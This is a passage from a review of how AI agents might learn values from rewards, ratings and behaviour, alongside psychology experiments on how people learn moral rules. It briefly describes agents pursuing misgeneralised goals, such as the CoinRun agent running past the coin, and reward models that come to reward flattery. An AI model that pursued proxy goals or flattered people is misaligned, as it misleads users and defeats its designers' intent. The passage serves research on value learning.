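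Vamplew and colleagues concede that methods with several rewards take more computation and are less developed. They also accept that the agent must eventually combine its objectives to choose an action. Unlike with a single reward, the agent receives separate scores and combines them itself, using a rule that its owner can change. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the same approach for language models whose users hold different values.

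The two sides are partly answering different questions. Vamplew and colleagues mainly ask whether an agent will balance its objectives well, while Silver and colleagues explain how an agent could acquire abilities that its reward doesn't specify. If Silver and colleagues are right, the kitchen robot might learn what a promise is because people stop cooperating with it when it lets them down. It could learn this even if its reward did not express a duty to keep promises. But it would have learned about promises because they help keep the kitchen clean, and it might break one whenever doing so would make the kitchen cleaner.

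## What can be inferred about values from ratings, rewards and behaviour

A designer who cannot write down a reward for honesty or promise-keeping can try to infer one from how people act and what they approve of, using any of several reward-learning methods. With all of these methods, different values can produce the same data, and collecting more of the same data does not always help.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

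Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make an agent's behaviour the best available. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first work out all such rewards. In each state, the agent's action must be worth at least as much as any alternative, so each alternative gives an inequality that the reward must satisfy.

Suppose an observer sees a human courier walk four moves to deliver a parcel when he could have dumped it at the first door. Let m be his reward for each of the first three moves, D for delivering and d for dumping. If γ is 0.9, delivery is his best choice whenever

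2.71m + 0.729D ≥ d

The courier robot's rewards of −1, 10 and 2 satisfy this, since 4.58 is more than 2. So do the rewards of a courier who enjoys walking and doesn't care about parcels (1, 0 and 0), and of one who fears getting caught (0, 0 and −5). The rewards of a courier with no preferences (0, 0 and 0) also satisfy it, because every action is then equally good.

Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, which allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its return. A courier whose return is 4.58 for delivering a parcel and 2 for not delivering it would then deliver about 93% of his parcels.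 An observer could estimate from his lapses how strongly he prefers delivery, but not whether he prefers it for the walk or for the parcel.

Watching a courier in other environments might show why he delivers his parcels. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set aside differences between rewards that never affect behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They prove that an experimenter who can choose environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove any other ambiguity about an agent's reward, unless the agent is indifferent to everything. The experimenter could offer the courier a short cut, which he would refuse if he loved walking, or let him dump parcels with no risk of getting caught. The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally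 and has the same reward function in every environment.

### Teaching a robot what someone values

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats value learning as a game between a person and a robot. This differs from passive observation, in which the learner sees only what people happen to reveal. The person knows the reward function, the robot starts with a probability for each possible one, and both receive the person's reward. The robot should learn what the person wants without coming to want it too. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, for example, it should learn to bring them coffee.

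In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, and only she knows θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she considers only her own two items, she will make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot will infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as teaching, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, and robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones.

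A person could similarly teach a robot about promises by going to some trouble to keep a trivial promise that everyone else has forgotten. But this works only if the robot already gives some probability to the possibility that her reward function includes keeping promises. The robot learns what this person values, so it will give weight to a promise made to someone else only if she does.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later introduced a faster method that does not assume the person is perfectly rational. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that several rewards can still fit the person's behaviour because the cooperative game takes place in a single environment. It recommends combining the game with multiple tasks.

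### Learning a reward model from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do one with about an hour of human feedback. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program picks out pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long.
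2. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
3. A reward model learns to give the clips scores that predict her answers.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn high scores, and its new behaviour supplies more clips.

For a language model, people compare written answers instead of clips. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

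P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer an honest answer to a flattering one. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that only the gap is meaningful. Scores of 1.39 and 0 give the same predictions as scores of 101.39 and 100.

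The model also requires preference odds to multiply across comparisons. If raters prefer the honest answer to the flattering one by 4 to 1, and the flattering one to a refusal by 2 to 1, the model requires that they prefer the honest answer to the refusal by 8 to 1. If the real odds for that last comparison are only 2 to 1, no set of scores fits all three. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then produces the scores that fit best, which depend partly on how often each pair appears in the data.

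### What a gap of 1.39 leaves out

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, examine what designers can learn when raters are anonymous and have to choose one of two answers. They prove that such data reveal only the average preference. In the example, 80% minus 20% gives an average of 0.6. Three very different groups of raters could produce it:

| Raters | Two raters disagree | One rater changes her answer when asked again | "Can't say", if allowed | Fitted gap |
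|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has an 80% chance of choosing honesty every time | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1.39 |
| 80% always choose honesty, 20% always choose flattery | 32% | 0% | 0% | 1.39 |
| 60% always choose honesty, 40% have no preference and toss a coin | 32% | 20% | 40% | 1.39 |

An 80–20 split in ratings can occur because everyone is unsure or because people have a lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by the variance in raters' average answers, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.64 for such a split. They show that this variance can be found by asking the same people twice, and that a "can't say" option shows how many have no preference. Christiano and colleagues offered that option but dropped those answers from the data.

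*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI video generators, includes a small test of this kind. One rater judged 750 pairs of videos twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time, whereas different raters agreed only 66.9% of the time on average. This suggests that much of the disagreement between raters came from stable differences in their judgments. However, only one person's repeat judgments were included, and she may have remembered some of her earlier answers.

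The gap between two options' scores in the reward model also doesn't reflect how much the choice matters to people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their comparisons. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If these students make up 80% of the total and each benefits 1 unit more from other content, while each of the rest benefits 10 units more from reading about the grant, then the grant information is better by 1.2 units on average. But 80% of comparisons favour the other content, so the reward model scores it 1.39 higher.

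Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, a rule voting theorists call Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) concludes that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average benefit across different types of people, though a second judgement from each rater allows a partial correction. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices also cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that designers need rankings of three or more answers to do so.

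Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tried it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict between the two standards. But the range doesn't show why raters chose as they did. One rater may choose the honest answer because lying is wrong, another because flattery tends to backfire, and a third because the honest answer is better written. If all three choose consistently, asking them again won't separate these reasons. A designer would need a pair of answers on which the reasons conflict, such as a clumsy truth and a well-written lie that nobody will discover.

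### Rewards that fit the same data

Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity several kinds of data leave. Suppose one courier's rewards for the four moves are −1, −1, −1 and 10, and another's are −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and 7. The second courier minds the walk less and likes the delivery less, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted total is 4.58 for both. Comparisons between complete trips therefore cannot distinguish these rewards, although comparisons between parts of a trip could.

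Occasional mistakes by raters can make their choices more informative. If raters always pick the option with the higher return, their choices reveal only how the options rank. If they make more mistakes when two options are close in return, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the frequency of mistakes also reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on people making mistakes in just the way the model assumes.

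The remaining ambiguity often does not matter while the agent stays in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same behaviour there, but they may lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that many common kinds of data may leave the learned reward almost unconstrained wherever actions have different effects from before. Data from several environments, or from sources with different ambiguities, can narrow the range of possible rewards.

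For example, a designer might consider two rewards for promises. Reward K gives +1 for keeping a promise and −1 for breaking it. Reward C gives +1 if the promisee ends up content and −1 if she ends up disappointed. Suppose that in each of 10,000 training cases, the promisee wants the promise kept and finds out what happened. K and C then give the same reward every time, so by Bayes' rule

odds of K over C after training = odds of K over C before training × 1

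A learner that initially assigns C three times the probability of K will still do so after all 10,000 cases. Yet the two rewards differ over the secret promise to burn a dead friend's notebook. K gives +1 for burning it and −1 for leaving it on the shelf, while C gives 0 for both.

A few cases like this are better evidence than thousands of ordinary ones. If raters compare burning the notebook with leaving it, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about 88% will choose burning if K is correct and 50% if C is. If ten independent raters all chose burning, the odds of K over C would rise by a factor of nearly 290. But their answers would also fit a reward for satisfying people's wishes, so the designer would still need cases that rule out that possibility.

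### Values and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the person whose values the designer wants to learn acts sensibly, apart from random slips. But suppose a man promises to phone his mother every Sunday and never does. He may not care about the promise, or he may care and keep putting the call off.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into action, including biases and bad habits. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. This holds even if the observer knows in advance what the agent would do in every situation, so watching the agent in more environments does not solve the problem. Amin and Singh's result about multiple environments does not apply here,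 because it assumes that the agent acts optimally.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Here the simplest explanations include some absurd ones, such as that the man values nothing and just acts as he does, or that he wants to do exactly what he does at every moment. A realistic account is longer because it has to include how forgetful he is and what he forgets. Preferring simplicity also doesn't rule out that he has the opposite of his apparent values and always does what he most wants to avoid. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof about planners, because it relies on a "reasonable" computer language for measuring simplicity and on a conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex.

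Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer a person's values from behaviour, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption might be that a man who apologises for not phoning and sets himself a reminder probably cares about phoning. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational.

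Ratings need such assumptions too. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which accounts for carelessness but not bias. If raters often choose flattery because it is pleasant to read, and would regret this on reflection, the reward model mistakenly rewards flattery as if they valued it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, observe that no one directly states a moral principle in inverse reinforcement learning or human feedback, and recommend combining learning with explicit principles. A principle against flattery could correct the raters' bias, but someone would have to decide that preferring flattery was a bias.

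### The coin at the end of the level

Even with a correct reward, an agent can learn the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward expressed. In a well-known example from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game about running and jumping past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common.

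Later that year Rohin Shah and colleagues published further examples. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected penalties. The researchers also gave a language model examples in which it asked for the unknown values in a sum before working it out. The model asked a needless question even when a sum had no unknowns. It was imitating the examples and received no reward for its questions, so goal misgeneralisation also occurs outside reinforcement learning.

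An agent trained on K, the reward for keeping promises, could similarly learn to keep promisees content instead, even though the reward was correct and its training scores were perfect. A human player would probably guess that the coin matters, because coins usually do in video games, but the CoinRun agent started without that knowledge.

### How much a yes or no can teach

Information theory limits how much missing knowledge rewards can supply. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information about the norm behind it, so 10,000 of them carry at most 10,000 bits, apart from what the agent's observations show. These rewards can form only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, so on their own they can distinguish at most that many norms.

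There can be far more possible norms than 10,000 rewards can distinguish. If situations differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible situations. If a norm can permit or forbid an act in each situation independently, specifying it takes 1,048,576 bits, and 10,000 rewards supply less than 1% of that.

Rewards usually carry less information than the maximum. If only 1% of rewards are penalties, each reward carries at most about 0.08 bits, and 10,000 rewards carry at most about 800 bits. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, each choice between two answers carries at most about 0.71 bits. A score out of five raises the limit to about 2.3 bits, but cases in which K and C agree still carry no information about which is correct.

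Agents can learn complicated behaviour from very little feedback. In one set of experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 human comparisons. Each comparison had four possible answers, so together they carried at most 1,400 bits. The robots learned from their own observations how their bodies moved, so the comparisons only had to convey which movements people wanted.

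Prior concepts could make moral learning easier in the same way. Suppose a language model has learned from text to recognise 1,000 norms, including "keep your promises". Picking out one norm from 1,000 takes about ten bits, so ten well-chosen yes-or-no rewards could be enough. But prior concepts can also cause a model to learn the wrong norm. If its earlier training favours "please people" over "keep your promises", and no reward distinguishes between the two, it will probably learn to please people.

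## Experiments on how people learn moral rules

People also have prior expectations about how broadly a new rule applies. Psychologists can study these expectations by inventing a rule, showing people a few violations of it, and asking what else it forbids. In other experiments, people make moral choices and see the consequences, which is closer to training on reward.

### One broken rule

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the size principle to explain why people usually take a new rule to be act-based. The principle favours the narrower of two rules that fit the same examples. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, participants read examples in which someone did something that caused a certain outcome. They extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to cases in which someone failed to prevent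 the outcome.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred that a rule was act-based from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle alone does not easily explain this. If the wide rule covers twice as many kinds of violation as the narrow one, a single example raises the probability of the narrow rule from 50% to only 67%. Unless the wide rule covers far more than twice as many, participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw any examples.

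Ayars and Nichols tested whether people learn what to expect of a new rule from the rules they already know. In their first study, participants learned either three act-based rules, which forbade only causing an outcome, or three consequence-based rules, which also forbade allowing it. Those who learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the next rule also forbade allowing an outcome. A second study found that this effect was stronger after three consequence-based rules than after one. In the third, participants saw examples of laws that punish only intentional acts or of laws that also punish accidents. Those who saw the second kind were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

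Simple counting would produce this pattern. Suppose a woman remembers nine act-based rules and one consequence-based rule, and expects new rules in the same proportion. She gives the next rule a 90% chance of being act-based. If she then learns one new consequence-based rule, the chance falls to 9 in 11, or 82%. After three new consequence-based rules, it is 9 in 13, or 69%.

These studies show that experience can shift the bias, but not that experience created it, since people could be born with a bias that evidence can change. Ayars and Nichols claim only that people might learn it. An agent trained on many rules, one after another, might learn a similar bias if its training included cases showing how far each rule extended.

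### Other groups and unmentioned acts

Some rules apply only to some people. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. One explanation for such rules is that children automatically treat a group's habits as rules for that group. In earlier experiments by Roberts and colleagues, children heard that creatures called Hibbles eat red berries and others called Glerks eat purple ones. Most said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat red berries.

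Partington and colleagues tested whether people could instead use statistical reasoning to learn that a rule applies to only one group. They showed 480 adults, and 120 children aged five to eight, violations of a new rule by members of one of two unfamiliar groups, such as the Glerks, and asked whether the rule also applied to the other group. Such violations can suggest that a rule covers only one group, even if nobody mentions the other. If the groups are equally large and a rule covers both, the chance that four randomly chosen violators are all Glerks is 1 in 16.

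Adults and the older children took account of such evidence, but children of five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless of what they had seen. Both adults and children extended rules to the other group more often than an unbiased statistical learner would. This is good evidence that people can learn a group-bound rule without a tribal bias. It is weaker evidence about how the Mbuti or anyone else came to hold their own group-bound rules, because the experiments used invented groups, which have no history of loyalty or conflict.

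Most rules also leave many acts unmentioned. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told adults about a farm with four barns, where the mice have a book containing only two rules. Forty people read that mice may visit the red and yellow barns, 40 that they must not, and 40 that they must. All of them then rated a visit to the green barn from 1 to 6:

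| Rule for the red and yellow barns | Green barn permitted | Green barn obligatory | Green barn forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit | 1.93 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 2.36 | 1.52 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 1.32 | 2.68 |

Participants inferred a prohibition from two permissions and a permission from two prohibitions, as Nichols and Gerald Gaus had found in 2018. They did not infer a new obligation from any of the rules. Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 of a planned 120 children aged four to six. When two barns were off limits, the older children were more likely than the younger ones to say that the green barn was allowed. When mice had to visit two barns, children and adults drew opposite conclusions about the third barn.

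A reward learner could partly imitate the adults. Suppose it starts by valuing every barn at 0. If visits to the red and yellow barns earn +1, it will prefer them to the green barn, and if they earn −1, it will prefer the green barn. But in both cases it will be indifferent between the green barn and staying outside, which is also worth 0. The adults had firm views because they assumed that the person teaching the rules knew them all and had chosen informative ones to state. The learner could draw the same inference from a score of +1 for the red barn only if it asked why its grader had rewarded that visit.

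### Thirteen dilemmas with outcomes

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025), Maier, Cheung and Lieder studied what people learn from consequences, without praise, blame or instruction. In one of their dilemmas a ferry is sinking, and a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking the rope ladder to the deck. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the people below him escape. Someone following a rule against killing would not push him, but someone counting the lives at stake, which Maier and colleagues call cost-benefit reasoning, would.

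In each of 13 dilemmas, participants made a choice, read what happened and rated the outcome from −100 to +100. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of two worlds. In the first, cost-benefit reasoning always worked. If a participant pushed the man, everyone else escaped, and if not, they all drowned. In the second, following the rule always worked. If a participant didn't push the man, he soon fell off by himself and the others climbed to safety. If a participant pushed him, his foot caught the ladder and brought it down, and everyone drowned.

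The four experiments had 387, 380, 834 and 727 participants. In the first, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last when that option worked, and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% when following rules worked. Later experiments found similar shifts. Over thirteen choices, a substantial minority of people therefore moved towards whichever approach led to better outcomes.

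Participants also rated how morally right each proposed act was before deciding, and these ratings changed less than their decisions. In the first experiment, the ratings shifted significantly towards cost-benefit reasoning when it worked, but the shift towards rules fell just short of significance. Neither shift was significant in the second experiment, although an analysis across the studies found an overall effect. Some participants may have learned which choices turn out well without changing their minds much about which are right.

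The lessons carried over to new questions. After the dilemmas, people in the cost-benefit world agreed more with statements that it can be right to harm some people to help more. In the second experiment, participants also divided £200 between two charities, knowing the researchers would carry out one person's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other supports conventional medical research. People from the cost-benefit world gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from the others. That difference was barely significant, and the third experiment, with more than twice as many people and three donation decisions, showed no clear difference on average across all participants.

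### Learning about strategies and learning about acts

Maier and colleagues had predicted that only some participants would carry the lesson over. When pushing the man saves the others, a participant can credit either the strategy of weighing costs and benefits or the act of intervening. These lessons lead to different choices in another dilemma, in which a vet who develops vaccines by experimenting on animals is deciding whether to quit. A participant who has learned to weigh costs and benefits will choose to stay, because the vaccines save more animals than the research harms, while one who has learned to say yes to the proposed act will choose to quit.

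The researchers built models of both kinds of learner. One version uses a formula common in reinforcement learning:

new value = old value + α × (rating − old value)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the rating is the participant's own score for the outcome divided by 100. Suppose both strategies start at 0, α is 0.3, and a participant who pushed the man rates the outcome +60. The value of cost-benefit reasoning rises to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, while the value of following rules stays at 0. The model chooses each strategy with probability proportional to e^(τ × value), where τ measures how strongly values affect choices. If τ is 3, the probability that it uses cost-benefit reasoning in the next dilemma is about 63%. The model of learning about acts makes the same calculation but adds the 0.18 to the value of "yes".

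This method is model-free, meaning it keeps a running value for each option without predicting what the option leads to. A model-based learner estimates the chances of different results. The researchers' version does this by counting good and bad outcomes. If it starts as though it had seen two of each, one good outcome raises the estimated chance of another from 50% to 60%.

The researchers fitted six models, including two that learn nothing, to each person's choices in the last three experiments. The table gives the estimated share of people whose choices each family of learning models explained best:

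| Experiment | Cost-benefit world: strategies | Cost-benefit world: acts | Rule world: strategies | Rule world: acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 89.4% | 5.2% | 27.9% | 67.3% |
| Third | 92.5% | 5.0% | 35.8% | 60.8% |
| Fourth | 85.5% | 11.1% | 41.9% | 53.5% |

Maier and colleagues suggest that rules are harder to learn about as a class because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, while the relevant rule might forbid killing in one dilemma and fraud in the next. Another possibility is that many people in the rule world learned not to intervene. Eight of the 13 dilemmas asked about the cost-benefit act, so someone who always said no would have followed the rule in those eight. The evidence that people learned a general moral policy is therefore much stronger for cost-benefit reasoning than for rules.

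In the third experiment, people whose choices indicated learning about strategies showed the predicted effect on donations. In the fourth, the researchers moved the final questions to a separate online study under another university's name, which participants took about two hours later on average. The effects persisted among strategy learners, so a wish to please the first experimenters probably doesn't explain them. Nobody has shown that the effects last for weeks or that they would hold when each strategy works only some of the time, though the researchers have preliminary evidence that people learn when the better option succeeds 70% of the time.

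Maier and colleagues conclude that at most about 5% of people are strict deontologists, who would keep following moral rules however badly this had turned out, because only about 5% of participants showed no learning in the modeling. This conclusion is too strong, because a participant who says yes more often after a few good results has not necessarily given up any principle. A person can also believe that some acts are wrong whatever happens and still think the results matter in most dilemmas.

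A more basic limitation of their formula as evidence about reward is that the number in it is each participant's own moral rating of what happened. To give the ferry outcome +60, people have to care that the passengers survived and decide how much the man's death counts against that. The models explain how such ratings change a person's strategy, but not how the person became able to make them.

### Learning not to hurt a stranger

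Other experiments replace the written dilemma with a simple choice that may give someone an electric shock. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 36 people, who sometimes chose for themselves and sometimes for a stranger.

The task has two steps, which we can picture as doors and rooms. Door A usually leads to the blue room and occasionally to the green one, while door B usually leads to the green one. Suppose a man picks door A and lands in the green room, and the stranger gets a shock. A model-free learner avoids door A next time because pain followed it. A model-based learner picks door A again because the green room now looks dangerous and door B usually leads there.

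Participants used both methods, but relied more on the model-free one when the stranger was at risk, because they were less likely to repeat a choice that had hurt the stranger. Simulations showed that neither method led to fewer shocks than the other in this task, so participants had nothing to gain by switching.

The researchers suggest that people avoid harmful acts by default, which could help explain why some feel that an act is wrong even when it would do more good than harm. Participants who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several also tended to rely more on model-free learning for the stranger, though the correlation was moderate (0.37) and came from an exploratory analysis of 36 people. Participants may also simply have put less effort into planning for somebody else. The researchers do not rule this out but think it unlikely, because participants treated the stranger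 differently from themselves only after a choice had caused pain, not after one had avoided it.

The brain scans suggest that learning to avoid pain for oneself and for a stranger involves both shared and separate signals. The ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, responded similarly to unexpected relief from pain whether the participant or the stranger was at risk. But a cluster in the thalamus responded in opposite directions for the two. The brain may therefore distinguish whose pain was avoided, although this task never required participants to trade their own pain against the stranger's.

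Results from adults may also be a poor guide to how children first learn moral rules. Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher (2025) report in *Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan* that people rely more on model-based learning as they grow up, then less in old age.

### Separate tallies of money and pain

*Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict* (Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people combine their own gain and another person's pain into one value. The study included 79 people online and 27 others in person, 25 of whom were in a brain scanner. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols. A "lucrative" symbol usually paid more but gave another person a painful shock, while a "considerate" one usually paid less and gave a mild shock. Each result followed its symbol 80% of the time. Participants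 had to learn what each symbol did by seeing the amount of money and a video of a face reacting to a shock.

Of the online participants, 29 came to favour the considerate symbol and 24 the lucrative one, while 26 showed no clear preference. These choices could not show how people stored what they had learned, because models with one combined value and models with two separate values fitted the first ten choices about equally well. Different rewards can fit the same behaviour in much the same way.

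The researchers therefore announced after ten choices that either the money or the shocks would stop, and looked at the next choice, before participants could learn anything new. Suppose a woman gives her own money a weight of 0.2 and the other person's pain a weight of 0.8. High pay and a mild shock count as +1, and low pay and a painful shock as −1. With odds of 80 to 20, the lucrative symbol averages 0.6 for money and −0.6 for shocks, and the considerate symbol the reverse. Once she has learned these averages, three ways of storing them give the same values until the shocks stop:

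| What she stores | Lucrative and considerate, before | Lucrative and considerate, after | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined tally | −0.36 and 0.36 | −0.36 and 0.36 | Considerate, as before |
| Two tallies, weighted when she chooses | −0.36 and 0.36 | 0.6 and −0.6 | Strongly lucrative |
| Two tallies, weighted as results arrive | −0.36 and 0.36 | 0.12 and −0.12 | Close to even |

When the shocks stopped, people who had favoured the considerate symbol began choosing about evenly between the two symbols, as did people who had favoured the lucrative one when the money stopped. The model in the bottom row predicted this best. Participants kept choosing as before if the outcome they cared less about stopped. They could also report which symbol tended to bring which result, though they were more accurate about the outcome they cared about more.

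This is direct evidence that people track money and shocks separately, but Fornari and colleagues point out that the design may have encouraged them to. Participants had a reason to do so if they knew that the money or the shocks might stop, or that they would be asked about each. People without a clear preference did not change their choices reliably in either case. Some participants may also have followed a simple habit, such as switching after several bad results, that none of the models included.

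In the group tested in person, people who gave more weight to money donated less of it to reduce someone's pain in a different task. Standard questionnaires about empathy and money did not predict donations. Activity in a brain network that responds to seeing pain tracked unexpected shocks whether or not a person cared more about money, but activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, varied with that preference. Selfish participants' brains may therefore register another person's pain much as other people's brains do and give it less weight later, although the sample was too small to rule out weaker differences.

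People who keep separate tallies could still combine them into a single number when they choose. The winning model adds the two weighted values before choosing, just as a designer might add up several rewards. But participants had seen the money and the shocks separately, so they could adjust when one of them stopped, which an agent given only the total could not do. Both tallies also concern somebody's gain or pain, so the experiment does not show whether people keep another tally for broken promises or unfairness.

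Some neuroscientists think the brain converts every consideration into a common currency before deciding. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (2026) reports an indirect test in which people made moral and visual choices about the same stimuli. One mathematical model of decision-making fitted both kinds of choice, but moral difficulty and visual difficulty produced different patterns of brain activity, with opposite effects in some areas. Moral decisions may therefore use the same kind of calculation as other decisions without using the same neural signals. The comparison does not show whether two moral considerations, such as harm and fairness, share a currency.

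### What participants bring with them

*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants learned arbitrary rules from being told which behaviours were morally correct. They settled on a dominant response within 30 trials, then applied the rules without further feedback. This resembles training on a scalar reward, since the feedback could be coded as +1 or −1. But the participants knew that the feedback was about morality, so they could use the concept of a moral rule they already had while learning which behaviours this particular rule allowed.

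People also come to moral learning willing to follow rules. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 English-speaking participants. In the basic version, participants were alone and anonymous, obeying an arbitrary rule cost them money, and breaking it hurt nobody. Between 55% and 70% obeyed anyway. Adults like these may need only to learn what a rule is before they start to follow it, whereas a newly built reward learner has no reason to follow a rule except the rewards attached to it. The experiment does not show where this respect for rules comes from, but years of earlier reward and punishment could partly explain it.

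Even in ordinary upbringing, children receive a mixture of signals. Partington and colleagues cite a 2008 study of conversations between parents and young children, which found that explicit moral instruction was rare and usually took the form of "no!" or "don't!" This weakens Nichols's picture of parents who state the rule, because a "no!" carries little more information than a penalty of −1. But the child can also see who objected, what had just happened and who was crying, and can compare the objection with what adults say about other people. On Railton's account, much of the learning comes from trying to predict such things.

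The experiments therefore give good evidence that consequences can change which moral policy a person follows. They give much less evidence about how people acquire moral concepts, because every participant could already understand a story about a sinking ferry or recognise a face in pain. To find out what a scalar reward can teach on its own, researchers need a learner that starts without that background.

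## Simulated agents with a moral term in their reward

A newly built simulated agent has never heard a story or seen someone in pain, so its designers have to supply any moral content through training. The most direct way is to write a formula for helping, fairness or harm into the reward.

### Early experiments

The agent mentioned earlier that had to choose between baking cakes and killing people comes from a 2016 paper by David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman. As Knoks and Slavkovik describe it, the agent earns a reward of 1 for baking three people a cake if baking is ethical, and 3 for killing them if killing is ethical. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and a wrong choice earns nothing. Baking immediately then earns 0.5 on average, killing immediately earns 1.5, and first asking a companion which act is ethical earns 2, so the agent asks. Without a companion,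 it would kill the three people despite a 50% chance that this was wrong.

The philosopher Julia Haas proposed in 2020 that an agent could learn to balance profit against fairness in a simulated ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse very unequal offers, so an agent rewarded only for money would learn to make moderately fair ones. If every responder refuses offers below 3 out of 10, the most profitable offer is 3. An agent that makes the same offers as people may therefore have no concept of fairness.

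In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) wrote whole moral theories into the reward. Each theory had its own reward function and a credence, the designer's degree of belief in it. They combined the theories by voting rather than adding their rewards, because nobody knows how many units of utilitarian reward equal one unit of deontological reward. When each theory had a fixed budget of votes for a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always determined the agent's choice, however many people were in danger.

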